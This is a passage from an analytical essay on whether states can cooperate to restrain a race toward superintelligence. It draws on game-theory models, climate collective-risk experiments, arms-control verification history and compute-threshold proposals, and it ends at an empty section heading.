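Sears wanted "existential security", meaning the survival of humankind, to replace national security as the main aim of policy. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who would gain power if it did. Nobody elects a representative of humanity, so whoever claims to speak for it also decides what it needs and which sacrifices are acceptable. States have often justified violence in the name of humanity or civilisation, and have at times excluded whole peoples from both. Hobson and Corry fear that a global security elite could pursue its own interests while presenting them as everyone's.

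The Baruch Plan illustrates this, although Hobson and Corry do not use it as an example. Baruch appealed to the survival of the world, but his plan let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage. He may have been sincere, but Soviet officials had reason to ask whether the plan put American security first.

They also distinguish risks from threats. A threat is direct and close, while a risk is a condition that might one day lead to harm. If governments may take emergency measures against mere risks, the emergency has no obvious end. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". Bostrom considered how civilisation could survive if somebody discovered a cheap and easy way to destroy it, and his possible answers included surveillance of everyone on Earth.

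This objection is serious when applied to permanent emergency powers, but weaker when applied to limits on the few companies that train the largest AI systems. Such limits would restrict far fewer people than Bostrom's surveillance, and legislatures could adopt them as ordinary law. Sears accepted much of the criticism. In a message that Belfield quotes, he asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and said that his own work had hidden differences.

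### Framing, interests and restraint

It is hard to show that the way leaders describe a danger changes what they do, because they may choose the description that suits a policy they already want. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 partly because its officials thought them of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons. It could therefore present the decision as a service to mankind without giving up much. An AI company or defence ministry that expects to gain from an AI race will likewise tend to be more convinced by accounts that treat AI as a matter of national security.

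Stalin's order of August 1945 suggests that interests can determine a state's response before any public argument starts. To show that framing matters in its own right, we would need cases in which a state's interests stayed much the same but its leaders came to see the danger differently. The American argument over missile defence in the 1960s is a plausible example, since strategists persuaded officials that a shield could make the country less safe, although the cost of the shield also helped their case.

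That case also shows that national security thinking can lead to restraint, which complicates Sears's argument. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) notes that although the Baruch Plan failed, states later agreed on limits to nuclear tests and on non-proliferation, and that safety technologies shared during the Cold War made accidental or unauthorised use less likely. Boudreaux and colleagues explain the non-proliferation treaty of 1968 by national interest. By then the two superpowers could destroy each other, and neither wanted other states to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do.

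Sears counted non-proliferation as a success for humanity, but it required little of the states that already had nuclear weapons. Out of national interest, great powers have been more willing to stop others from acquiring dangerous technology than to give up their own. If AI follows that pattern, the United States and China may agree to keep the most dangerous systems from terrorists and smaller states while continuing to build such systems themselves.

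Some strategists want to use the rivalry between states to restrain them. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world with superintelligence. The powers would not need to trust each other or care about humanity, but each would have to recognise such an attempt in time and be sure that its sabotage would not start a war.

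Lewis-Jones thinks the security of humanity will prevail only if states come to see it as part of their own security. This is less demanding than Sears's hope that humanity's security would replace national security. A government that puts its own country first can still fear an AI system that nobody can control, because its own power stations and armed forces would be among the targets. But it has to believe that its own country's system could be the one that escapes.

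## When shared fear is enough for cooperation

A government that fears losing control of its own AI systems has a reason to hold back, but it also has to consider how its rivals would respond. This makes restraint a collective-action problem, in which each state may gain by leaving the effort to others, though all would gain if all contributed. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how much fear is needed to overcome the problem. Economists and biologists have also studied it in experiments where students could lose real money.

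### Two states and one gamble

Suppose two states can each race to build a superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead. Any racing also carries a probability *p* of a disaster in which each state loses 100. The figures are invented, but the average results show how fear of disaster changes the choice.

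| What the states do | Result for any *p* | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| One races alone | Racer 10 − 100*p*, other −10 − 100*p* | Racer 5, other −15 | Racer −10, other −30 |
| Both race | −100*p* each | −5 each | −20 each |

At 5 per cent, racing is always the better choice. A state whose rival holds back gets 5 by racing instead of 0, and a state whose rival races gets −5 instead of −15. So both race and end up with −5, although both would have got 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states know about the danger, but it is too small to outweigh the advantage of racing.

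At 20 per cent, the best choice depends on the rival. If the rival holds back, it is better to hold back too (0 instead of −10). If the rival races, the danger exists anyway, and holding back means falling behind as well (−30 instead of −20), so racing is better. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and which one happens depends on trust. The game changes at *p* = 10 per cent, where the expected loss from a disaster equals the advantage.

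More fear reduces the trust that restraint requires. If *t* is the chance that the rival will hold back, holding back is better on average when

*t* > 10 / (100*p*).

At *p* = 11 per cent, a state has to be about 91 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. At 20 per cent, it has to think this more likely than not, and at 40 per cent, a one-in-four chance is enough.

Trust stops mattering if a second racer makes the disaster much more likely. Suppose one racer creates a 20 per cent risk and two create 35 per cent. Joining a rival's race now has a payoff of −35, which is worse than the −30 from letting the rival race alone, so restraint is best whatever the other does. For this to hold with these payoffs, the second racer has to add more than 10 percentage points to the risk. That is plausible if close competition makes developers careless, but less so if the danger comes mainly from anyone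 building a superintelligence at all.

### When the two states disagree about the danger

If one state believes *p* is 20 per cent and the other believes it is 5 per cent, the less worried state will race. The more worried state can foresee this, and its best reply is to race too, even though it thinks a race is worth −20 to both sides.

The same thing can happen when both states put the risk at 20 per cent but each thinks the other puts it at 5 per cent. Each state therefore has to know that the other is afraid, and that the other knows they both are. Joint scientific assessments can help with this, as well as informing each government about the risk. But a state that is behind also gains if its rival slows down, so it has a reason to exaggerate its fear, and the rival has a reason to doubt what it says.

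The worried state could also pay the other not to race. In the example, the less worried state gives up 5 by forgoing the chance to race alone, while the worried state gains 20 if nobody races. Any payment between those amounts, perhaps in advanced chips or a share of the profits from AI, would leave both better off by their own estimates, provided the worried state could check that the other was not racing.

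Perceived risk can also change after an agreement. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* points out that researchers usually treat it as fixed, although countries' policies are likely to affect it. If several years of restraint pass without a disaster, leaders may conclude that the danger was never very large and start racing again.

### Two names for the AI race

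Researchers disagree about which of these games describes AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. Both assumptions are often used to justify racing, but they argue that under them a race would make great-power war and loss of control more likely, and would undermine liberal democracy. However, a decisive military advantage also makes winning more valuable. If the advantage in the example were 50 instead of 10, *p* would have to exceed 50 per cent before holding back became the best reply to restraint. Their conclusion therefore holds only if the dangers grow by more than the prize.

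*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, models two identical countries that develop AI either at a normal pace or at an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. In the model, both countries tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks, and cooperation becomes more stable when the risks are greater. This is close to the pattern in the table, though the paper's title seems to suggest otherwise. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, likewise finds that adding existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

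Much of the disagreement is therefore about numbers. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* illustrates this with sliders that let readers enter their own estimate of the chance of doom. It argues against the familiar claim that "if we don't build it, they will". In the 20 per cent column above, that claim is a good argument for racing only if the other side really will race, and each side may be making the prediction true by acting on it.

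### What students did when they could lose everything

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put 180 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the group had collected €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had left. If not, they lost all of it with a probability the researchers announced at the start. The players could see one another's payments but could not talk.

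A fair share was €20, so a player in a group that shared the cost equally would keep €20 for certain.

| Chance of losing everything | Average amount kept if nobody paid | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |

When the risk of loss was 10 per cent, failure was reasonable because paying cost more than the expected loss. At 50 per cent, paying and not paying were equally good on average, and nearly every group failed. At 90 per cent, players would keep five times as much on average if everyone paid an equal share than if nobody paid, yet only half the groups succeeded. The other half narrowly missed the target, so their players paid heavily and then usually lost the rest of their money. High risk made people cooperate more, but it did not make success reliable, even in small groups with a known target.

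### Why an unknown threshold is worse than an unknown harm

Negotiators rarely know exactly how much action is enough to prevent a catastrophe. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how two kinds of uncertainty affect cooperation, in an experiment with 400 students. Uncertainty about how much players would lose in a catastrophe made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know the threshold for triggering one.

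In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) measured how cooperation changes with the amount of uncertainty about a threshold. In their experiment, 500 students in groups of ten bought poker chips that stood for cuts in emissions. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15. The threshold was either exactly 150 chips or a number that a computer drew at random from a range centred on 150.

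Consider a player who is about to buy one of the expensive chips. It costs €1 and returns €0.05, so the net cost is €0.95. If the threshold is known and the group is one chip short, withholding the chip brings a certain loss of €15, so it pays to buy it. But if the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of *R* chips, one chip changes the chance of catastrophe by only 1/*R*. Buying it is worthwhile when

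15 / *R* ≥ 0.95,

or when *R* is no more than about 15.8. Wider ranges turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

| Threshold | Expected loss from withholding one chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 |

The six less successful groups in the 145-to-155 game each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. In the three wider games, only one group had any chance, at 7 per cent. Before buying, each player had also announced how many chips they meant to contribute. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent contributed at least that many, but when the range was widest, only 18 per cent did.

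Uncertainty about the harm does not weaken cooperation as uncertainty about the threshold does, because each contribution remains as decisive as before. If missing a known threshold cost anything from €10 to €20, with every amount equally likely, the average loss would still be €15, and withholding the last chip needed would still cause it. When the threshold is uncertain, nobody can be sure that their chip will make the difference. Barrett told Climate Central that countries have an incentive to do too little unless scientists can reduce uncertainty about the threshold almost to zero.

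Knowledge of AI is much closer to the widest range than to a known threshold, because nobody knows how capable a system would have to be before people could no longer control it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals to regulate AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The proposed limits run from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. A company that trains a slightly larger system can therefore tell itself that this system is very unlikely to be the one that escapes control, and so can each competitor.

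The students at least knew the odds of each possible threshold, whereas for AI even the odds are unknown. Research on this harder case is inconclusive. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites some experiments in which groups did worse without knowing the odds, and others that found no significant difference.

Governments could agree on their own threshold, such as a limit on computation. But crossing it would not by itself cause a disaster, so fear of disaster would not deter states from exceeding it slightly. Governments would need some other penalty, and Barrett and Dannenberg recommend measures like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer.

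### How far students can stand in for states

Barrett and Dannenberg's players chose only once, whereas states watch one another for years. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a longer game played by 240 people, mostly students, in groups of six. As in Milinski's experiment, each player had $40 and tried to keep as much of it as possible over ten rounds, but players could also announce targets and pledges. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and halfway through the game some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

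At a threshold of $120, 90 per cent of the groups that knew the threshold would have succeeded, compared with 30 per cent of those that stayed uncertain. The figure was 40 per cent for groups given a vague warning (between $84 and $156) and 70 per cent for those given a precise one (between $108 and $132). Each condition had only ten groups, and the difference between 30 and 70 per cent was not statistically significant, although people clearly paid more after the precise warning. Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132, or $22 per player, that would have guaranteed their safety.

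These results suggest that better science could help states cooperate even after years of inaction. Tests that show more exactly when an AI system becomes uncontrollable could serve the same purpose as the precise warning in the game. But the game's warning came from the organisers, and nobody had a reason to dispute it. States might dispute a warning about AI if it came from a rival government or a company with something to sell.

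Other differences from real negotiations make the experiments look too optimistic. The players had equal wealth, faced the same rules and answered to no voters. They risked a few dozen euros or dollars, not their country's security, and nobody could use what they had saved to attack the others. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that included inequality. The software forced three poor players to pay the maximum in the first three rounds and three rich players to pay nothing, and the rich kept paying much less once they could choose. Groups did much better when players could exchange pledges, because the rich pledged to make up the difference.

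States, however, can inspect one another, punish cheats and link one agreement to another, while the students could only watch and talk. Talking helped more than a strictly selfish calculation would predict. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, a chance to share feelings and expectations improved results even in culturally mixed groups, although the real free riders ignored it.

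The experiments therefore can't reliably predict how often states will succeed, but they are more useful for identifying what makes cooperation easier. The effect of an uncertain threshold follows from the incentives, and it appeared among student participants in several experiments with different rules.

### A halt that serves each state's own interest

In the May 2026 paper *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel, Lode Lauwaert and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. They examine when a leading state and a lagging one would each choose to pause out of self-interest.

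In the model, a state that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, so *W* measures how much winning matters. A state that pauses takes no risks. A state that races is faster but, if it wins, has only a probability *s* of keeping control. The paper sets *s* at 0.85, which means a 15 per cent chance of disaster. Losing control costs both states *C*, measured against the value of winning. *P* is a state's chance of winning if both pause, and *B* measures how much racing improves its chances. A state should answer a pause with a pause when

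*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *P*)(1 − e^(−*B*)) / (1 − *s*) − 1.

Pausing while the other state races is the better choice when

*C* ≥ *sW*(1 − *P*)(e^*B* − 1) / (1 − *s*) − 1.

Setting *B* = 1 for illustration gives these minimum values of *C*.

| The state's position | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, winner takes everything (*W* = 1) | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Evenly matched, loser gets half as much as the winner (*W* = 0.5) | 0.05 | 1.4 |
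| 90% likely to win, winner takes everything | Any cost | Any cost |
| 10% likely to win, winner takes everything | 2.8 | 7.8 |

When *C* falls between the two values in a row, the choice to pause or race depends on trust, as it does at 20 per cent in the simpler example. Anyone who thinks loss of control could end humanity would put *C* far above 8, where pausing is the better choice in every case in the model. Sharing the benefits also helps a great deal, because states then have less to lose by coming second and less reason to race.

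In the unequal rows, it is the laggard that has to be persuaded to stop, not the leader, as is commonly assumed. The leader in this model expects to win anyway and gains little from haste, while the laggard can improve its chances only by taking risks. A leader who wants a moratorium may therefore have to offer the laggard a large share of the benefits. This reasoning applies only if both know who is ahead. If each believes it is behind, both have a laggard's reasons to race.

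The case for a pause is weaker if racing is much safer than the model assumes. If the risk of disaster were 1 per cent instead of 15 per cent, with the same gain in speed, evenly matched states would need *C* to reach about 31 before even a mutual pause was stable. A leader who trusts the country's engineers to keep the risk low could therefore accept the model's equations and still race.

### Is perceived risk rising?

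Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see AI as dangerous, and so may be closer to these conditions than people think. They cite the extinction statement of 2023 and polls from the same year, in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction and 61 per cent of Americans thought it threatened humanity. They also cite President Biden's executive order, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley, and the network of AI safety institutes that governments agreed to set up in 2024.

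The paper's examples are good evidence that governments noticed the danger in 2023 and 2024, but weak evidence that their fear has kept growing. A single poll can't show a trend, and by early 2025 the executive order had been revoked and the summits had turned away from the most extreme risks. The AI incidents of 2026 and the US–China channel for discussing them support the argument better than most of the paper's examples.

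The model also depends on what leaders believe, which public polls do not measure. President Trump, for example, has publicly dismissed a danger that worries most Americans. One of the paper's seven authors, Anthony Aguirre, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. His affiliation is a reason to check the optimistic reading of the evidence, though it does not affect the algebra.

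### Companies, other countries and lost benefits

Both the RAND report and the moratorium paper acknowledge that states do not make all the decisions about AI. Private companies build most leading systems, and they bear only part of the losses from a disaster. Suppose a company would gain 10 by winning but could lose at most 30, because bankruptcy limits its losses. At *p* = 20 per cent, its expected loss is only 6, so it races when its government would prefer mutual restraint. A government can correct this by law, but the party in power also wants to win elections, and Roussel and colleagues note that its short-term interests may conflict with the country's long-term ones.

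Trust is harder when more countries are involved. Suppose a state at *p* = 20 per cent has five rivals instead of one, and any of them could overtake it. It still needs a better-than-even chance that none of them races, so if the five decide independently, each must be about 87 per cent likely to hold back. Milinski told the news agency IPS that "as groups get larger, cooperation goes down". For now this objection is weaker for AI than for the climate, because few countries could build the most advanced systems soon, but it would become stronger as the technology became cheaper.

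The hardest objection is that some benefits, such as new medicines, can come only from development. Suppose each state that races also gains *G* from the technology itself, whether or not it wins. At *p* = 20 per cent, mutual restraint remains stable only if *G* is below 10. Between 10 and 20, the states face a prisoner's dilemma again. Above 20, both prefer a race to mutual restraint. People who expect enormous benefits from AI and people who expect a catastrophe can therefore reach opposite conclusions even if both understand the game.

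The moratorium paper largely avoids this problem through its definition of a pause. In its equations, when both states pause, one of them still wins the full prize, but safely. This describes slow and perfectly careful development better than it describes a halt. If a pause brought neither state anything, and the winner of a race took everything, a state that raced alone would gain on average unless *C* was at least 5.7. In the paper's version, that threshold is 1.1 for evenly matched states.

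Each state would give up much less under a narrower agreement. Scholefield and colleagues propose strict oversight only above a set amount of computation, with a network of AI safety institutes that could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Most medical and commercial uses of AI could continue under such a rule. However, each state would have to be able to tell whether the other was secretly training a system above the limit.

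## Why some technologies are easier to control by agreement

Two states can fear the same technology, want to avoid an arms race, and still fail to agree on limits because neither can safely let the other check what it is doing. Inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also learn things that would help their own country win a war. Political scientists have used this problem to explain why the great powers limited warships and long-range missiles but not anti-satellite weapons, and to judge whether states could limit AI.

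### What inspectors see besides weapons

Arms races, like wars, are wasteful because both sides would save money by agreeing on the outcome in advance. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom do so because it is dangerous to let the other side monitor them. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete in their view, because a state that meant to comply could let the other side check.

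In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. The watching has to be good enough to make secret arming a bad bet, which they call the transparency requirement. It must also not reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement, which is the security requirement. If later payoffs count as much as present ones, the first requirement is

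[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] · *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*,

where *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, *τ* the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, *S* what the two states save by having an agreement, *G* what the cheat gains from the new weapon, and *k* what the effort costs.

Suppose *λ* is 20 per cent, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. A weapon worth 30 to a state that cheats requires a detection rate of at least 37.5 per cent, and one worth 50 requires at least 87.5 per cent. If satellites and spies already detect half of all cheating, the states can limit the first weapon without inspectors but need them for the second. If any inspection good enough to catch more than 70 per cent of cheating would also expose the inspected country's air defences, they cannot limit the second weapon.

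The model implies that if inspectors could learn whether a state was cheating and nothing else, states could always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon or deep their distrust. This result relies partly on the generous assumption that inspectors may miss a violation but never accuse an innocent state.

Iraq is the most striking of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed this. The inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide a weapons programme, and to question the security office that had concealed the earlier programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected his life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams, so inspections that could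 show Iraq had disarmed could also put him in danger. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without this trade-off. That is too confident, since the US government had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

Britain resisted inspection in the early 1930s because it had too few weapons. The minister in charge of the navy worried about revealing "the bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was relying on a British promise of protection against Germany.

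Careful design of inspections can reduce the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to enforce a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. Later in the talks, American negotiators proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987.

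### Two features that matter

Whether inspection is necessary, and how much it reveals, depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), reduce this to how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Wide use matters because inspectors examining a common technology will also learn about many other things.

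| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles from 1970: the superpowers agreed limits and checked them by satellite | Large warships: the great powers agreed limits in 1922 and 1930 and relied on their own intelligence |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: under the 1968 non-proliferation treaty, states let inspectors into civilian plants | Anti-satellite weapons from 1970: talks failed three times between 1978 and 1989 |

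Nuclear plants can make fuel for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to check which they are making. States accepted these inspections because inspecting a reactor reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. When West German officials objected to the inspections in 1967, they worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but not that the inspectors would learn about the rest of the country's defences.

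Space weapons were harder to control by agreement. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the necessary inspections could pose an "unacceptable risk" by revealing sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are both hard to recognise as weapons and widely used.

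A technology can become easier or harder to control by agreement as it develops. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. By the end of the decade, the missiles were going into underground silos and the space rockets were not. Vaynman and Volpe think this difference made the agreements of the 1970s possible, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. The effects of the two changes are hard to separate because they came at about the same time, and because a silo is easy to recognise only if a satellite can photograph it.

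Vaynman and Volpe applied their theory to 24 technologies, some of which changed over time, giving 29 cases. By their own scoring, 23 cases strongly support the theory and none contradicts it, but they knew the outcomes when they did the scoring, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Their summary table also gives chemical weapons and modern biological weapons the same scores (hard to recognise, rare in armies, common in industry) but puts only biological weapons in the dead zone. If the two technologies score the same, the theory cannot explain why their treaties turned out so differently.

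### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States had already renounced biological weapons because it saw little military use for them, but Soviet leaders disagreed. In the 1970s they built a network of supposedly civilian institutes, Biopreparat, whose scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed bad meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed how large the programme was, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

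From 1995 the treaty's members tried to add inspections. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and could expose the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence laboratories. Vaynman and Volpe expect both problems in the dead zone.

States agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention because germ weapons had little military value and had long been stigmatised, not because compliance could be verified. States had banned their use in war in 1925, and few wanted to defend them in public. Those that did not want the weapons gave up little by joining, and the treaty did not stop the Soviet Union, which wanted them most.

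Even with better detection, states would still have needed to be willing to respond to violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The Soviet case partly fits this argument. The United States publicly questioned the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk in 1980 and later accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, but it lacked proof and did not withdraw.

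### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. Members must declare and destroy their chemical weapons, and an organisation in The Hague sends inspectors to watch them do it. The inspectors also visit commercial plants that make or use chemicals on the treaty's lists. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state must let the team in, but it may cover equipment and lock away papers unrelated to the treaty. According to Vaynman and Volpe, chemical companies had pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets.

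By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile of chemical weapons, about 72,000 tonnes. They were less successful with states that lied. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and handed over some 1,300 tonnes, but the treaty body's investigators later found that the Syrian air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a state that requests one and finds nothing would be embarrassed.

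Gas had been notorious since the First World War, and Iraq's use of it in the 1980s revived the fear. Gas had also lost much of its military value, because well-equipped troops had masks and protective suits and the superpowers had nuclear weapons. Despite this, states kept large stockpiles for decades to deter or answer a gas attack. They needed some assurance that their enemies were giving up their stockpiles too, and the inspections provided it. Verifiability therefore probably mattered more in this case than in any of the others, though the end of the Cold War also made inspections much easier to accept.

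### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that lets states add rules on particular arms, banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The ban took effect in 1998 and has no inspectors. It does not cover lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or disable optical equipment, even if they blind somebody by accident.

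Few armies relied on blinding lasers. The United States had been developing laser weapons that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale in 1995. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned against such weapons for years, with the help of doctors who described what sudden blindness would do to young soldiers. The Pentagon dropped its opposition to a ban a few weeks before the final agreement.

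Vaynman and Volpe class lasers as easy to recognise, but the treaty separates two kinds of military laser by their designers' intent, which an outsider can't easily see. Armies may keep to the ban mainly because they have little desire for the weapon. Stigma also had more effect here than in the other cases, because it developed before soldiers, manufacturers and generals had reasons to defend the weapon. The ban is therefore good evidence for acting early, but it gives little reason to think that early action is enough when a weapon would be very useful.

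### Autonomous weapons

Since 2014, the same convention has hosted talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The convention's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. According to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

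Fear was widespread, and the UN secretary-general, the pope and the Red Cross had all called for binding rules. In October, 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that a proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to start negotiating actual rules failed. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

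Autonomous weapons are much more valuable than blinding lasers. An armed drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link is useful in a war like the one in Ukraine. Autonomous weapons are also hard to recognise, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval to fire and one that does not can be the same machine with different software. The owner could change that software within hours of an inspection.

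| | Military value | Stigma | Means of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Low to the United States, high to the Soviet Union | Strong | None | A ban in 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly broke |
| Chemical weapons | Falling | Strong | Declarations and inspections | A ban in 1993; members destroyed all declared stocks, but Syria cheated |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Strong before wide use | None | A ban in 1995 |
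| Autonomous weapons | High and rising | Growing | None agreed | Two more years of talks |

Military value best explains the different results, because the three bans all covered weapons that at least some major powers could do without. Fear cannot explain them, because people feared all four technologies. States did not need verification to sign, but it seems to have helped where they still had large stockpiles to give up.

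Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, without the states that object, as earlier campaigners did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. A treaty on autonomous weapons might strengthen the stigma against them, but it would not bind the states most likely to build them.

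### Where frontier AI fits

Frontier AI also seems to fall in the dead zone, because the same model can help to repair software or attack it, and the same companies, chips and data centres serve hospitals, advertisers and armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe expected efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because an inspector would need access to a system's inner workings, which would reveal too much about everything else the system did.

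There are two reasons to treat this forecast with caution. First, their study left out technologies that only improve or form part of other weapons, such as microprocessors. Much military AI is of this kind, so the 29 cases are an uncertain guide to it. Second, they were thinking of limits on military AI, whereas a limit on how large a system anyone may train would apply to a defence ministry and a chatbot company alike. Inspectors would have to measure a system's size but not work out what it was for. That would make inspection easier, but states would have to restrict civilian uses as well.

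Inspections could still expose secrets, because an inspector in a data centre is close to a company's most valuable designs, and possibly to military work on the same machines. If Coe and Vaynman are right, keeping the largest training runs in buildings used for nothing else would reduce this danger, because inspectors would have fewer other secrets to find.

### What outsiders could count

Hatz notes that researchers often treat advanced chips as AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. Very few companies can make them, so the parties to an agreement could track them from the factory to their owners. Large data centres are visible from the air and use enormous amounts of electricity. A big training run also uses thousands of chips for weeks or months.

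How visible a training run is depends on the limit on computation states choose. Scholefield and colleagues list limits from treaty proposals and existing laws. A chip of the kind companies used for training in 2024 does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days. Dividing a limit by the 100-day figure gives the number of chips needed to reach it in that time.

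| Operations used in training | Where the figure appears | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | The strictest treaty proposal | Less than one; a single chip takes a month |
| 10^23 | A proposed Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation | 29 |
| 10^25 | The European Union's AI Act, as a sign of systemic risk | 2,900 |
| 10^26 | President Biden's 2023 order, for reporting | 29,000 |

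A state could hardly hide 29,000 chips running together, but it could fit 29 in an ordinary office building. The limits that would cover the most systems are therefore the hardest to check, and enforcing them would require a register of nearly every advanced chip in the world.

Counting chips does not show what they are used for. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally record a coded snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to check that the record matched the snapshots. Like the sensor at the missile factory, this method is meant to let inspectors check one thing while revealing as little else as possible.

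### What they could not see

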